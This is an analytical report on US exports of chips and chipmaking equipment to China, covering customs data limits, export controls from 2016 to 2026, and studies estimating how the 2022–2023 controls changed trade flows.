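# The value of US chip and chipmaking equipment exports to China

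## What do the export figures count, and what do they miss?

The United States sells China finished computer chips and the machines and materials for making chips. The US government has restricted both kinds of exports on national security grounds, most heavily through two sets of export controls in October 2022 and October 2023. People often use the dollar value of the remaining exports to judge how much American firms have at stake in China and how much advanced technology China still gets from them.

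*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (2020), an early study by Saif Khan for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used official customs statistics to tally these exports. The statistics showed sales of chips and chipmaking machines rising in the years before 2020. But customs statistics record goods that physically leave the United States, so they miss much of what American chip companies sell in China, because the companies make it, or have it made, in other countries.

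### Chips, tools and materials

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon, that carries electronic circuits. According to industry figures Khan cites, logic chips, which process data, made up 42 percent of world semiconductor sales in 2019. Memory chips made up 26 percent, and analog chips, which handle continuous signals such as voltage or sound, made up 13 percent. The rest were simpler devices (light-emitting diodes, sensors and single transistors). AI chips, such as Nvidia's H20 or Huawei's Ascend, are logic chips built to train or run AI models in data centres.

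Factories called fabs use semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME) to make chips on thin discs of silicon, or wafers. Deposition tools lay down films a few atoms to a few thousand atoms thick, lithography tools project a circuit pattern onto the wafer, and etching tools cut the pattern into the film. Other machines inspect, test and package the result. The materials include the wafers, the masks that hold the pattern, light-sensitive chemicals called resists, and various gases.

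### How a shipment becomes a statistic

An exporter, or its agent, files an electronic form with the US government for each shipment. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Guide to the U.S. International Trade Statistical Program*, each form covers goods going from one exporter to one foreign importer on a single carrier. The filer picks a tariff code from Schedule B, a list of about 10,000 codes, and states the value and destination. The Census Bureau adds up the forms. Most countries share the first six digits of each code (the HS code), which makes international comparison possible.

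Several conventions affect how to read the totals:

- The value is the price of the goods delivered to the port of export. It leaves out loading and onward freight.
- The destination is the country where someone will consume or further process the goods, as far as the shipper knows. A shipper who does not know names the last country it is aware of.
- Forms are compulsory only above $2,500 per code. The Census Bureau estimates the trade below that line and puts it under a separate catch-all code, so small parcels of chips drop out of the chip figures.
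- A shipment counts whether or not anyone has bought it. A toolmaker that sends a machine to its own Chinese subsidiary has exported it.

The recipient's nationality does not matter either. An etching tool for a fab that South Korea's Samsung owns in China counts as an export to China.

### The codes and their limits

Khan built his three series from these codes:

| Goods | Codes in Khan's count | Other goods under the same codes |
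|---|---|---|
| Chips and related devices | 8541, 8542 | Solar cells and LEDs (in 8541) |
| SME | 8486, 8480.71.4000, 8543.70.2000, 8543.90.1100, 9030.82, 9031.41 | Machines for making solar cells and flat-panel displays |
| Materials | Ten narrow codes within headings 3818 (wafers), 2804 (silicon), 2849 (silicon carbide), 2825 and 8112 (germanium and related materials), 3701 and 3707 (photographic plates and chemicals) | High-purity silicon for solar panels, some photographic chemicals |

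The overlap with solar and display manufacturing is a problem because China dominates solar manufacturing and has a very large display industry. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, which uses a similar list of codes for SME, says that its codes include solar machinery and parts for flat-panel machines, and that they miss some SME. It leaves out 8486.30, the code for complete flat-panel machines, whereas Khan lists all of heading 8486.

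For anyone interested in AI, the problem is worse for chips than for equipment. At six digits, heading 8542 splits into processors (8542.31), memory (8542.32), amplifiers (8542.33) and everything else (8542.39). The processor code covers both a data-centre AI chip worth tens of thousands of dollars and the fifty-cent controller in a washing machine. Many AI chips fall outside 8542 altogether, because a processor mounted on a circuit board or built into a server usually counts as a computer or computer part, under headings 8471 and 8473.

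The codes also don't separate restricted goods from unrestricted ones. Hayakawa (2024), in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations*, had to treat every product under 8542 and 8486.20 (machines for making chips) as controlled, though he knew only some were. He points out that this makes any measured effect of the controls look smaller than it was.

### What falls outside the data

Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm design chips and pay other companies, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. When such a chip is shipped from Taiwan to Shenzhen, nobody files a US export form. The design files sent from California to Taiwan do not appear in the goods data either, as Khan notes. Chip-design software is also hard to count, especially when the vendor supplies it as a cloud service. The separate US accounts for trade in services do include licence fees, but the monthly version doesn't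 break trade down by country.

*Direct exports* are goods leaving the United States for China, as recorded by US customs. *China revenue* is what a company reports earning from customers in China, wherever the goods were made. A firm like Nvidia can have billions of dollars in China revenue and almost no direct exports.

The figures are also harder to interpret because US statistics list Hong Kong, a trading hub through which many chips pass, separately from mainland China. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that much of what the United States has recorded as exports to Hong Kong later appeared in Chinese data as imports from the United States. Hayakawa therefore counts Hong Kong as part of China. US export law does too, but the Census Bureau's total for "China" excludes it. Adding Hong Kong captures the rerouted goods but also includes some that stay there or go on to other countries.

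Re-exports, by contrast, raise the figures. These are foreign goods that enter the United States and leave again in substantially the same condition. Total US exports include them, so a Korean memory chip that passes through a distributor's warehouse in Texas can count as a US chip export to China. The Census Bureau publishes a separate "domestic exports" series, which excludes re-exports and is better for any question about American production.

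Khan's figures are also not adjusted for inflation. Chip prices change far more than overall prices do. Memory prices, for example, fell steeply in 2022 as pandemic demand faded. A drop in export value can therefore mean fewer chips, cheaper chips, or a shift from advanced models to basic ones, which is why Hayakawa looks at quantities and unit prices as well as values.

### Why Chinese import data disagree

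Chinese customs publishes its own figures for imports of chips and chipmaking equipment from the United States. They differ from the US export figures mainly because the US classifies exports by destination, while China classifies imports by origin.

In April 2025, the state-backed China Semiconductor Industry Association told its members that a chip's origin is where a fab processed its wafer, regardless of where it was packaged, Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. American designers that outsource manufacturing therefore escaped China's retaliatory tariffs on US goods, according to InnovationAus' *US outsourced chipmakers will escape China's tariffs*. Under the same rule, if Intel processes a wafer in Oregon and packages the chips in Malaysia before they go to China, the US records an export to Malaysia, and China records an import from the United States.

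Smaller differences add to the gap. Chinese import values include freight and insurance. Goods that leave California in late December arrive in January, so China counts them in the next year's total. The *Report on the Statistical Discrepancy of Merchandise Trade*, a joint US–Chinese study, found that middlemen often added value by repacking goods or simply marking them up for resale, mostly in Hong Kong. That finding concerned Chinese goods bound for the United States, as did a review by the Congressional Research Service (2020), which also attributed the discrepancy to differences in how goods were valued and how their origin and destination were recorded. There is no obvious reason why chips going to China would be different.

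### Three shipments

This hypothetical example uses invented prices. An American company designs an AI chip in California, has TSMC make it in Taiwan, and sells 500 to a Chinese buyer for $20,000 each. A second American company sells two identical etching tools to a Chinese fab for $5 million each, one from its plant in the United States and the other from its plant in Malaysia. Everything ships directly to China, the chips are unmounted, and freight and insurance add 1 percent.

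| Shipment | US exports to China | Chinese imports | China revenue in company accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 AI chips, made in Taiwan | Nothing | $10.1 million, from Taiwan | $10 million |
| Etching tool, built in the United States | $5 million | $5.05 million, from the United States | $5 million |
| Etching tool, built in Malaysia | Nothing | $5.05 million, from Malaysia | $5 million |
| Total | $5 million | $20.2 million, of which $5.05 million from the United States | $20 million |

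US customs records a quarter of the business and none of the AI chips. US data count any American parts in the Malaysian tool as exports to Malaysia. If the toolmaker moved the rest of its production to Malaysia next year, US exports to China would fall to zero, even though the Chinese fab would still receive the same machines.

Company accounts are an imperfect substitute for export figures. A company may assign a sale to the country where it sends the bill, so an order billed to a Chinese firm's Singapore office would count as Singapore revenue. The accounts also include spare parts and servicing, and few companies publish much detail by product.

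Since January 2026 there has been an exception to the first row. That month the US government opened a licensing route for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, on condition that an independent laboratory in the United States test them before export (Mayer Brown, 2026). The chips had to travel through the United States instead of going straight from Taiwan (TrendForce, 2026), and the government collected a 25 percent duty on entry (Transport Topics, *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff*). Under the Census Bureau's definitions, such chips should count as US re-exports to China, while Chinese customs would still record them as Taiwanese. The route may already be closing. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then said it had stopped shipping (Ya Libnan, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*,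 2026, a Reuters report).

### What the controls restrict

An export control either forbids an export or requires a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It classifies goods under its own system, which is more technical than the tariff codes and does not correspond neatly to them.

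Some controls apply to an item no matter who buys it. BIS keeps a list of these items, based largely on one agreed by the 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2020 the US list covered the most advanced lithography machines but not etching tools or graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. Other controls apply to particular buyers. Exports to organisations on the Entity List need a licence, often with a presumption that BIS will refuse it. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020. Controls can also depend on how an item will be used. An exporter that needs no licence to sell a Chinese factory a machine for making car chips would need one if the chips were for the military.

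US export controls also apply to some goods made abroad. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product needs a US licence if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, generally 25 percent for China and zero for certain items. American design work does not count towards that share once it is inside a physical chip, so in 2020 the rule did not cover an AMD processor made in Taiwan. The *foreign direct product rule* closes much of that gap by covering foreign goods made with specified American technology, software or equipment. BIS extended it in 2020 to stop fabs anywhere from using American tools to make chips for Huawei. The controls therefore affect sales that the export statistics do not count. If BIS refuses a licence for a Taiwan-made chip, for example, the designer's China revenue falls but US direct exports do not change.

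The October 2022 controls added two groups of restrictions, summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). One covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and anything destined for a Chinese supercomputer. The other covered chipmaking equipment essential to making advanced chips, and other goods bound for fabs that make them. Hayakawa lists which chips count as advanced: logic chips at 16/14 nanometres or below (a label for successive generations of manufacturing technology) or with non-planar transistors, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and working memory at 18 nanometres or below. Fabs making older kinds of chips could generally still buy American tools.

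Nvidia's A100 and H100 fell under the 2022 rule. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The October 2023 controls covered those chips too. Under the new test, according to Rhodium Group's *All In*, a data-centre chip needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default, if its "total processing performance" (a score for raw computing power) is at least 4,800. It also needs one if it scores at least 1,600 and has at least 5.92 points per square millimetre. The density test stops buyers from wiring together many small chips to match a forbidden large one. The A100 has 6.04 points per square millimetre on a die of 826 square millimetres, for a score of about 4,990, so it needs a licence under either threshold.

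The same package extended controls to more types of SME, including older lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML that Chinese fabs could use for advanced chips, and applied licence requirements to more countries through which goods might reach China. The SME rule took effect on 17 November 2023. Nvidia announced the H20, another chip for the Chinese market, that month.

When a Chinese company rents time on a server in Malaysia, it imports nothing, so the rental does not appear in either country's customs data on US–China trade. The latest BIS rule, in force from 19 November 2026, requires licences for data centres abroad that use controlled chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,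 Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers.

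## How much did the United States sell to China before October 2022, and why did sales grow?

US direct exports of chips and SME to China grew for most of the period from 2014 to 2021, then declined. In Khan's data, which cover 2014 to 2019, SME exports more than doubled and chip exports rose, while exports of chipmaking materials fell. Total US exports to China held steady until 2018 and dropped in 2019, during the trade war. According to *How the United States marched the semiconductor industry into its trade war* (Bown 2020), China's retaliatory tariffs spared integrated circuits and SME, which helps explain why exports of these goods did not fall with the total.

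Khan published his annual values only as charts. *The Health and Competitiveness of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industry* (VerWey 2019) puts US SME exports to China at $1.9 billion in 2014 and $4.4 billion in 2018. These figures imply that China's share of all US SME exports rose from 13 to 20 percent over that period. VerWey, then an analyst at the US International Trade Commission (USITC), left out re-exports and used the USITC's own list of codes, so his figures may not match Khan's exactly.

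The United States exported an estimated $7.2 billion to $14.4 billion of chips to China in 2021. The best evidence for the total comes from Oregon's first congressional district, where Intel has its largest American factories. The district exported $7.2 billion of chips to China that year, over half the national total, according to the US-China Business Council's *US Export Report 2022* (2022). One company's decisions about where to make and package its chips could therefore change the national total a great deal.

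Processors were the main type of chip the United States exported to China. Bown notes that tariff code 8541, which includes solar cells and LEDs, made up only 10 percent of US semiconductor exports to China in 2017, so those goods can't have distorted Khan's chip series much. Bown also puts the US share of China's semiconductor imports at 5 percent. That share greatly understates China's importance to American chip companies, since more than a third of their sales were to companies there.

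Exports kept rising after Khan's series ends. China bought more American chips and SME in 2020, and in 2021 US exports of SME to China rose by another $1.6 billion, according to the USITC. These SME exports fell in 2022, according to a news summary in The Aerospace Corporation's *Chip equipment exports to China tumble as U.S. pushes decoupling*.

| Goods | 2014 to 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
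| SME | More than doubled ($1.9 billion in 2014, $4.4 billion in 2018) | Rose | Rose by $1.6 billion | Fell |
| Chips | Rose | Rose | Rose, to between $7.2 billion and $14.4 billion | Processors fell |
| Materials | Fell | – | – | – |

Sales began to fall before the October 2022 controls. In Hayakawa's monthly data, which count Hong Kong as part of China, US processor exports peaked around mid-2021 and chipmaking equipment exports started to decline in the second half of that year. He thinks the worldwide surge in chip demand during the pandemic, and its collapse in 2022, may explain much of this.

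Khan doesn't explain the fall in sales of materials. The codes he uses for materials include high-purity silicon for solar panels, so the fall may have had little to do with chips. He offers several explanations for the growth in sales of chips and SME, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Fewer tools under control

Khan attributes the growth mainly to looser controls, especially the removal of one kind of etching tool from the US control list in September 2016. The tool does anisotropic plasma dry etching, which uses an electrically charged gas to cut straight down into a film without cutting sideways, so a fab can make narrow, deep features. According to BIS, the control applied to tools for features of 65 nanometres or less that also etched evenly across the whole wafer. Chips made with these tools go into radars and military communications as well as phones.

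US law allowed an industry to challenge a national security control on the grounds that the target country could get equivalent goods elsewhere. SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, brought such a challenge in July 2014, arguing that China already made comparable etching tools. In China, BIS officials visited a company that made them and a foundry (a fab that makes chips for other firms) that used one. The resulting notice in the Federal Register (2015) concluded that Chinese tools were good enough and available in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective, but it gives no figures for Chinese output. The United States then proposed removing the tools from the control list it shared with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The members did so in 2015, and the United States removed the tools from its own list on 20 September 2016.

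The decision mattered to American firms because they dominate the world market for etching equipment. Lam Research had roughly 60 percent of that market, according to an industry estimate that VerWey cites, and Applied Materials was another leading supplier. The most expensive tools still under export controls were lithography machines, and US companies sell few of those.

Licence applications for SME exports to China then fell. In 2018 there were only seven, for a trade worth $4.4 billion, and BIS approved them all. Khan reasonably infers that the controls by then covered almost no SME exports. Some fabs, including those of Samsung and SK Hynix, could receive controlled tools without individual licences under a standing authorisation for "validated end-users". But SMIC left that scheme in 2016, which should have increased applications.

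It is harder to establish that Chinese fabs bought more American tools because of the change. The timing fits, since SME exports climbed quickly from 2016, but China was also buying more from other countries. VerWey reports that China's imports under heading 8486, which include some machinery for display panels, grew from $11.1 billion in 2014 to $30.6 billion in 2018, faster than US exports did. A narrower industry measure, sales of wafer fab equipment in China, rose from $3.4 billion in 2013 to just over $7 billion in 2017. American exporters seem to have roughly kept pace with a fast-growing market. South Korea's SME imports also more than doubled between 2014 and 2018, and a decision about what China could buy can't explain much of that growth.

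This comparison is not decisive either, because the Wassenaar change also freed Japanese competitors such as Tokyo Electron to sell etching tools to China, so American firms could have gained sales without gaining market share. A better test would compare sales of etching tools with sales of tools that were never controlled, such as wafer polishers. Khan's series combines all the tools, but the test is feasible with Chinese customs data, which have a separate code for dry plasma etchers.

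Khan also mentions a 2014 reform that moved some military-grade semiconductor technology from the strict US Munitions List to the Commerce Department's more permissive list. His data series don't separate those goods, so they can't show how much the reform added to sales.

### Readily granted licences

When exporters did need a licence, they usually got one. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that officials approved most licences for chipmaking equipment bound for China, even though US policy was to keep China at least two generations behind the leading edge. Khan's figures for all goods show that the rates of approved, denied and returned applications were stable from 2014 to 2018, with more denials in 2019. Applications for exports to China took four to five weeks on average in the earlier years and nearly seven weeks in 2019.

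A steady approval rate can't by itself explain why exports grew. Licensing wasn't an obstacle in 2014 either, when SME exports were less than half as large. The approval rate also weakens the case that the etching decision increased exports. If BIS was already approving most applications, dropping the licence requirement mainly saved exporters paperwork and a month's wait, unless the requirement had deterred many companies from applying.

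Licensing data do not cover that last group. Khan calculates that over 98 percent of all US exports to China in 2019 were not subject to controls, but warns that this figure leaves out licences the government refused and sales companies never attempted because they expected a refusal or did not want the trouble of applying. The figure also covers every kind of export, from soybeans to aircraft, so the controlled exports, though less than 2 percent of the total, could still equal a substantial share of a much smaller category like chips.

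Khan used more detailed licensing records for 2010 to 2018, which BIS released under a freedom of information request. The number of applications in them doesn't match BIS's published reports, and Khan left out the dollar values because they had odd outliers. The records also mix shipments of goods with "deemed exports", in which a foreign national working in the United States gets access to controlled technical data. Most of the 2018 fall in semiconductor applications for China was in technical data, the category that includes deemed exports. Chinese nationals received 35 percent of all deemed export approvals that year, down from 60 percent over the previous five years. This affected hiring at American chip companies but doesn't appear in the customs figures.

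### New fabs and the subsidies behind them

China's construction of new fabs is the best-supported explanation for the growth in SME exports. The government published a national plan for the chip industry in 2014 and the broader *Made in China 2025* strategy a year later. VerWey reports that by 2019 at least 30 new fabs or production lines were scheduled, 13 of them for foundry work. Planned memory fabs alone had announced costs of $54 billion to $84 billion. New fabs need tools regardless of licensing requirements, which explains why Chinese purchases from other countries grew too.

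It is less clear how much of the building depended on subsidies. Khan cites a US congressional commission's finding that the Chinese government was subsidising purchases of more chipmaking equipment than the fabs needed. But foreign companies were also expanding in China (Intel in Dalian, Samsung in Xi'an, SK Hynix in Wuxi and TSMC in Nanjing), and the export figures include American tools for these plants.

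Some of the growth was also part of a worldwide rise in SME exports, from $46.8 billion in 2014 to $83 billion in 2018. VerWey's *What's Causing U.S. Semiconductor Equipment Production and Exports to Grow?* (2019) attributes the rise to demand from East Asian chipmakers, particularly memory producers, and to a growing market in refurbished tools for older kinds of chips.

Finished chips exported to China mostly went into the phones, computers and other electronics that China assembles for itself and the rest of the world, so new fabs don't explain the growth in these exports. VerWey cites estimates that China made 90 percent of the world's smartphones and 65 percent of its personal computers.

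### Stockpiling

Chinese companies had good reason to stockpile ahead of future bans, but mainly from 2018 onwards. Huawei stockpiled American components for a year before it went on the Entity List in May 2019, according to Khan. Stockpiling probably doesn't explain the growth in SME exports before 2018, when American policy was still becoming more permissive.

The evidence is stronger for 2020. In a trade deal that took effect that February, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, including chips and chipmaking equipment. By October, China's purchases of both were higher, relative to what it had been expected to buy, than its purchases of any other product in the deal. Bown thinks fear of export controls is a more likely reason than a wish to honour the agreement.

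The USITC attributes part of the 2021 increase in chip exports to China to stockpiling by Huawei and SMIC. It says the firms were trying to limit the impact of sanctions that took effect in September 2021, but that date appears to be a mistake, since the main measures against both companies date from 2019 and 2020. Purchases in 2021 may have been a precaution against tighter rules later, but demand for chips was also unusually high worldwide that year.

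Trade data can't show whether fabs bought SME to stockpile it or to expand, because a tool produces the same customs record whether a fab installs it at once or stores it for two years. A fab might buy more than its current capacity requires, as Khan describes, either to prepare for a ban or to grow. Records of when tools entered service, or of how heavily fabs used them, would help distinguish stockpiling from expansion.

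### Did the restrictions of 2018 to 2020 reduce exports?

The tightening that began in 2018 hurt particular Chinese companies but did not stop overall exports from growing. Fujian Jinhua, a memory chipmaker accused of stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron, was added to the Entity List in October 2018. It had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing the tools. Staff from Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and Jinhua halted operations in 2019. American toolmakers lost a customer, but their industry's exports to China in 2019 were still more than double the 2014 level.

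Hayakawa found no statistically significant change in US processor exports to China after the Huawei listing, using monthly trade data from 36 exporting countries from 2018 to 2023. To account for worldwide swings in demand, he compared US exports of a product to China with US exports of it to other countries, and with other countries' exports of it to China. One reason for the result may be that BIS refused licences only for certain items, such as those for 5G equipment. Rival phone makers such as Xiaomi and Apple may also have bought the chips that Huawei would have bought. Some US companies kept supplying Huawei from factories outside the United States, which would lower direct exports without depriving Huawei of chips.

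SME exports also held up despite the export controls of 2020. In April BIS widened the licence requirement for goods with a military end use, and in September it told toolmakers that this applied to SMIC. It added SMIC to the Entity List in December. SEMI reported that by the summer its members had lost $17 million in sales of American goods to firms unrelated to Huawei because of the May 2020 extension of controls aimed at Huawei. That was a very small share of exports worth billions of dollars a year.

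The mix of tools may have changed, though. Hayakawa estimates that after the SMIC listing, the average price of US chipmaking machines sent to China fell by 44 percent while the number rose by 88 percent. Total value therefore rose by about 5 percent, which is not statistically significant. He suggests that Chinese buyers switched from expensive tools for advanced chips to cheaper ones for older chips, perhaps in a hurry to buy before further restrictions. This fits the terms of the listing, since BIS would by default refuse only items uniquely needed for chips at 10 nanometres or below. But the tariff code covers many kinds of machine, and a shift between kinds would also change the average price.

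The clearest losses were in other countries' exports to China. Hayakawa estimates that South Korea's memory chip exports to China fell by 39 percent after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule in August 2020, and that the Netherlands sold China fewer chipmaking machines after BIS added SMIC to the Entity List. He found no significant change in the value of Taiwan's main chip exports to China or of Japan's chipmaking equipment exports.

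## What happened to exports after the 2022 and 2023 controls?

US direct exports of chips to China were already falling before the October 2022 controls and began to recover only in the second half of 2023. Direct exports of chipmaking equipment dipped, recovered a little, then fell by about a third in 2025. US toolmakers' sales in China were still several times larger than the direct exports recorded by customs, largely because the companies now build many of their machines in Southeast Asia.

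### Direct exports since 2022

Chinese purchases of US-made chipmaking equipment fell to $349 million in November 2022, the first full month of the controls. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, charts monthly exports as reported by the exporting countries. In these data, US exports of chipmaking equipment to China declined mildly after October 2022 and recovered modestly in the second half of 2023 and early 2024.

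The larger drop came in 2025. China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States fell more than 34 percent that year to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. But its chipmaking equipment imports from all countries reached a record $51.1 billion, according to Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Both analyses use Chinese customs data.

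| Year | China's SME imports from all countries (Silverado) | From the United States (Silverado) | From the United States (Nikkei Asia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $42 billion, implied by 2024 growth | – | – |
| 2024 | $49.2 billion | – | About $3 billion, implied by the 2025 fall |
| 2025 | $51.1 billion | About $4.6 billion, implied by a 9 percent share | About $2 billion |

Rounding can't explain the gap between the two figures for US-made SME in 2025. The two sources also rank suppliers differently. Silverado lists the United States as China's fourth-largest supplier, just behind Singapore, while Nikkei Asia puts Malaysia, at $3.4 billion, well ahead of the United States. The sources almost certainly used different tariff codes. Nikkei Asia doesn't state its codes, but a narrower list than Silverado's would explain its lower figure. Silverado's 2024 total comes from its *China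 Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*.

The choice of codes also changes how 2025 compares with the low of November 2022. Exports averaged about $170 million a month in 2025 by Nikkei Asia's count, less than half the November 2022 figure, but about $380 million by Silverado's. Either way, the American share of a growing market shrank, from 23 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2025 according to Silverado.

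In the charts by Bonnet and colleagues, US chip exports to China began falling in the second half of 2021, before the 2022 controls, and kept falling throughout 2022. They started to recover in the second half of 2023. Figures for 2026 will be hard to compare with these, because Nvidia's licensed H200 chips should count as re-exports.

### Why toolmakers' China revenue is so much higher

Nikkei Asia reports that the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. That is more than nine times Nikkei's figure for China's direct imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States, and about four times the figure implied by Silverado's data.

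American toolmakers' factories abroad account for much of the gap. In 2025 China imported a record $5.7 billion of SME from Singapore, up more than 17 percent, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than double the 2024 figure. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the increase came mainly from American toolmakers expanding there. Lam is building up production in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. China's 2025 tariffs on American goods may have given customers another reason to prefer tools built outside the United States.

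Even if American companies had made every one of those Singaporean and Malaysian machines, which is unlikely, adding them to direct imports from the United States would give only $11.1 billion. Several other things could make up the remaining $8 billion:

- Toolmakers also earn money from servicing machines, which customs does not record, and from spare parts, many of which have tariff codes outside the usual SME lists.
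- American companies build some tools in other countries, such as Israel and South Korea.
- When a company ships a machine to its own Chinese subsidiary, the value it declares may be lower than the price the fab eventually pays.
- Fiscal 2025 ended in June for Lam and KLA and in October for Applied Materials, so their revenue includes part of 2024, when direct exports were higher.

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected sales data from these three companies, as well as the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The five had $38 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2024, 39 percent of their worldwide total. That was 66 percent more than in 2022, which implies about $23 billion that year. The committee estimates that these companies have 80 to 85 percent of the world market, so their 2024 revenue from China, which includes services, is roughly consistent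 with Silverado's figure of $49.2 billion of imports that year.

The fall in direct exports partly reflects where American companies build their tools, so it overstates the drop in American equipment reaching China. Moving production abroad does not exempt these companies from US controls. The committee notes that the government has applied the foreign direct product rule to tools made in countries such as Malaysia, South Korea and Israel, including tools made by American subsidiaries.

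### Did the controls reduce chip exports?

Bonnet and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the controls from other changes in the market. They used monthly exports from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Singapore, though some of the Asian series end earlier. They counted Hong Kong and Macao as part of China. The data cover 32 six-digit product codes, of which 17 are for equipment, 13 for chips and related products, and 2 for wafers.

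They then identified which codes each of four rounds of US controls affected, leaving out additions to the Entity List. The first two rounds, in June 2020 and August 2022, affected only chips. The October 2022 and October 2023 rounds (the latter dated to November 2023, when it took effect) each affected 5 equipment codes and 11 chip codes.

The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in exports of controlled goods to China with the change in exports of the same goods to other countries, and with the change in exports of uncontrolled goods to China. If only the controls caused these changes to differ, the difference is the effect of the controls.

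The main estimate is that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21.6 percent. This estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 39 percent to no change. A second version, which averages percentage changes across products regardless of dollar value, gives a fall of 36 percent with stronger statistical support. Adding all other traded goods to the comparison changes the main estimate to a fall of 26 percent, significant at the 5 percent level.

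Exports were worth between $7.2 billion and $14.4 billion in 2021, so a fall of 21.6 percent from that level would be $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion a year. Bonnet and colleagues compare the fall to the effect of a 4.3 percent export tax, assuming that each 1 percent rise in price cuts exports by 5 percent. That figure is an average across the few chips that became almost impossible to export and the many that exporters could still sell freely.

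A chart by the consultancy McKinsey shows no visible drop in US chip exports after the controls. Both results can be right, because the study estimates a fall relative to what would have happened without the controls. For example, exports of controlled chips to China might stay flat while exports of the same chips to other countries grow by 25 percent. If exports of uncontrolled goods grew equally to all countries, the study would estimate a 20 percent fall, though a chart of controlled chip exports to China would show no drop.

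The estimate may also include part of a decline that began before the controls. US chip exports to China had already been falling for a year when the controls began in October 2022, while exports to the rest of the world held fairly steady. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that their own chart shows no clear break at that point. Comparing average exports before and after the controls can therefore attribute some of the earlier decline to them. Stockpiling by Chinese companies in 2020 and 2021 would inflate the estimate further by raising the baseline.

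Hayakawa also estimates that US processor exports to China fell after October 2022, by 56 percent in number and 64 percent in value. Exports of other types of chip fell by 30 to 35 percent in value. Average processor prices did not change significantly, so he concludes that China bought fewer American processors, but of much the same kind. His estimates are larger partly because he compares US sales to China with rival countries' sales there. If a Chinese buyer replaces an American chip with a Korean one, US sales fall and rival sales rise, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the controls.

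The results for chips from other countries are mixed. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant change overall, but a 26 percent fall for Taiwan and a 37 percent rise for Singapore. Hayakawa found no significant change in Taiwan's main chip exports. But after the United States restricted Nvidia's best chips in August 2022, he found that Taiwan shipped about 40 percent more goods to China under code 8473.30, which covers computer parts including graphics cards. He attributes this to Nvidia's slower A800 and H800.

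### Did the controls reduce SME exports?

Bonnet and colleagues found no significant effect on US exports of chipmaking equipment. Their best estimate is a 19 percent rise, with a 95 percent range from a 5 percent fall to a 49 percent rise. For the other six exporters combined, they estimate a 66.2 percent rise, worth about $11.45 billion a year. The EU's exports rose by 139 percent, Singapore's by 94 percent and Japan's by 65 percent, while Taiwan's fell by 38 percent.

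By contrast, Hayakawa found that the value of US exports of chipmaking machines to China fell by 63 percent after October 2022, with declines in both quantities and average prices. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two studies treat Chinese demand.

| | Bonnet and colleagues | Hayakawa |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2017 to August 2024 | January 2018 to September 2023 |
| Controlled SME | Five codes | One code, 8486.20 |
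| Main comparison for US exports | US sales of the same goods elsewhere, and of uncontrolled goods to China | Adds other countries' sales of the same goods to China |
| Estimated effect on US SME exports to China | No significant change | Down 63 percent |

Hayakawa adjusts for changes in China's demand for each product. If Chinese fabs doubled their purchases from all other suppliers but bought the same amount from American ones, he would record a 50 percent fall for the United States. Bonnet and colleagues would record no fall if American sales to other countries were also flat. They could not make the same adjustment because it would have removed the effect on other exporters that they wanted to measure.

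Comparing their own estimates gives a measure closer to Hayakawa's. If US exports rose by 19 percent and other countries' by 66 percent, US exports ended up about 28 percent lower than if they had kept pace. Hayakawa's figure is probably larger partly because his method gives a small supplier's sales as much weight as Japan's. His data also end before the October 2023 controls. US prices and quantities swung widely in the months before October 2022, which makes his starting point less reliable.

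The rise in other countries' exports isn't all due to US controls either. China was building fabs with heavy state support, so it would have bought more chipmaking machines anyway. The uncontrolled goods in the comparison include vacuum pumps, filters and heat exchangers, which many industries use, so their sales would rise more slowly during a fab-building boom. When Bonnet and colleagues adjusted for Chinese demand within broader, four-digit product groups, the estimated rise shrank from 66 to about 37 percent but remained highly statistically significant. They found no sign that exports of controlled and uncontrolled goods were following different trends before the controls.

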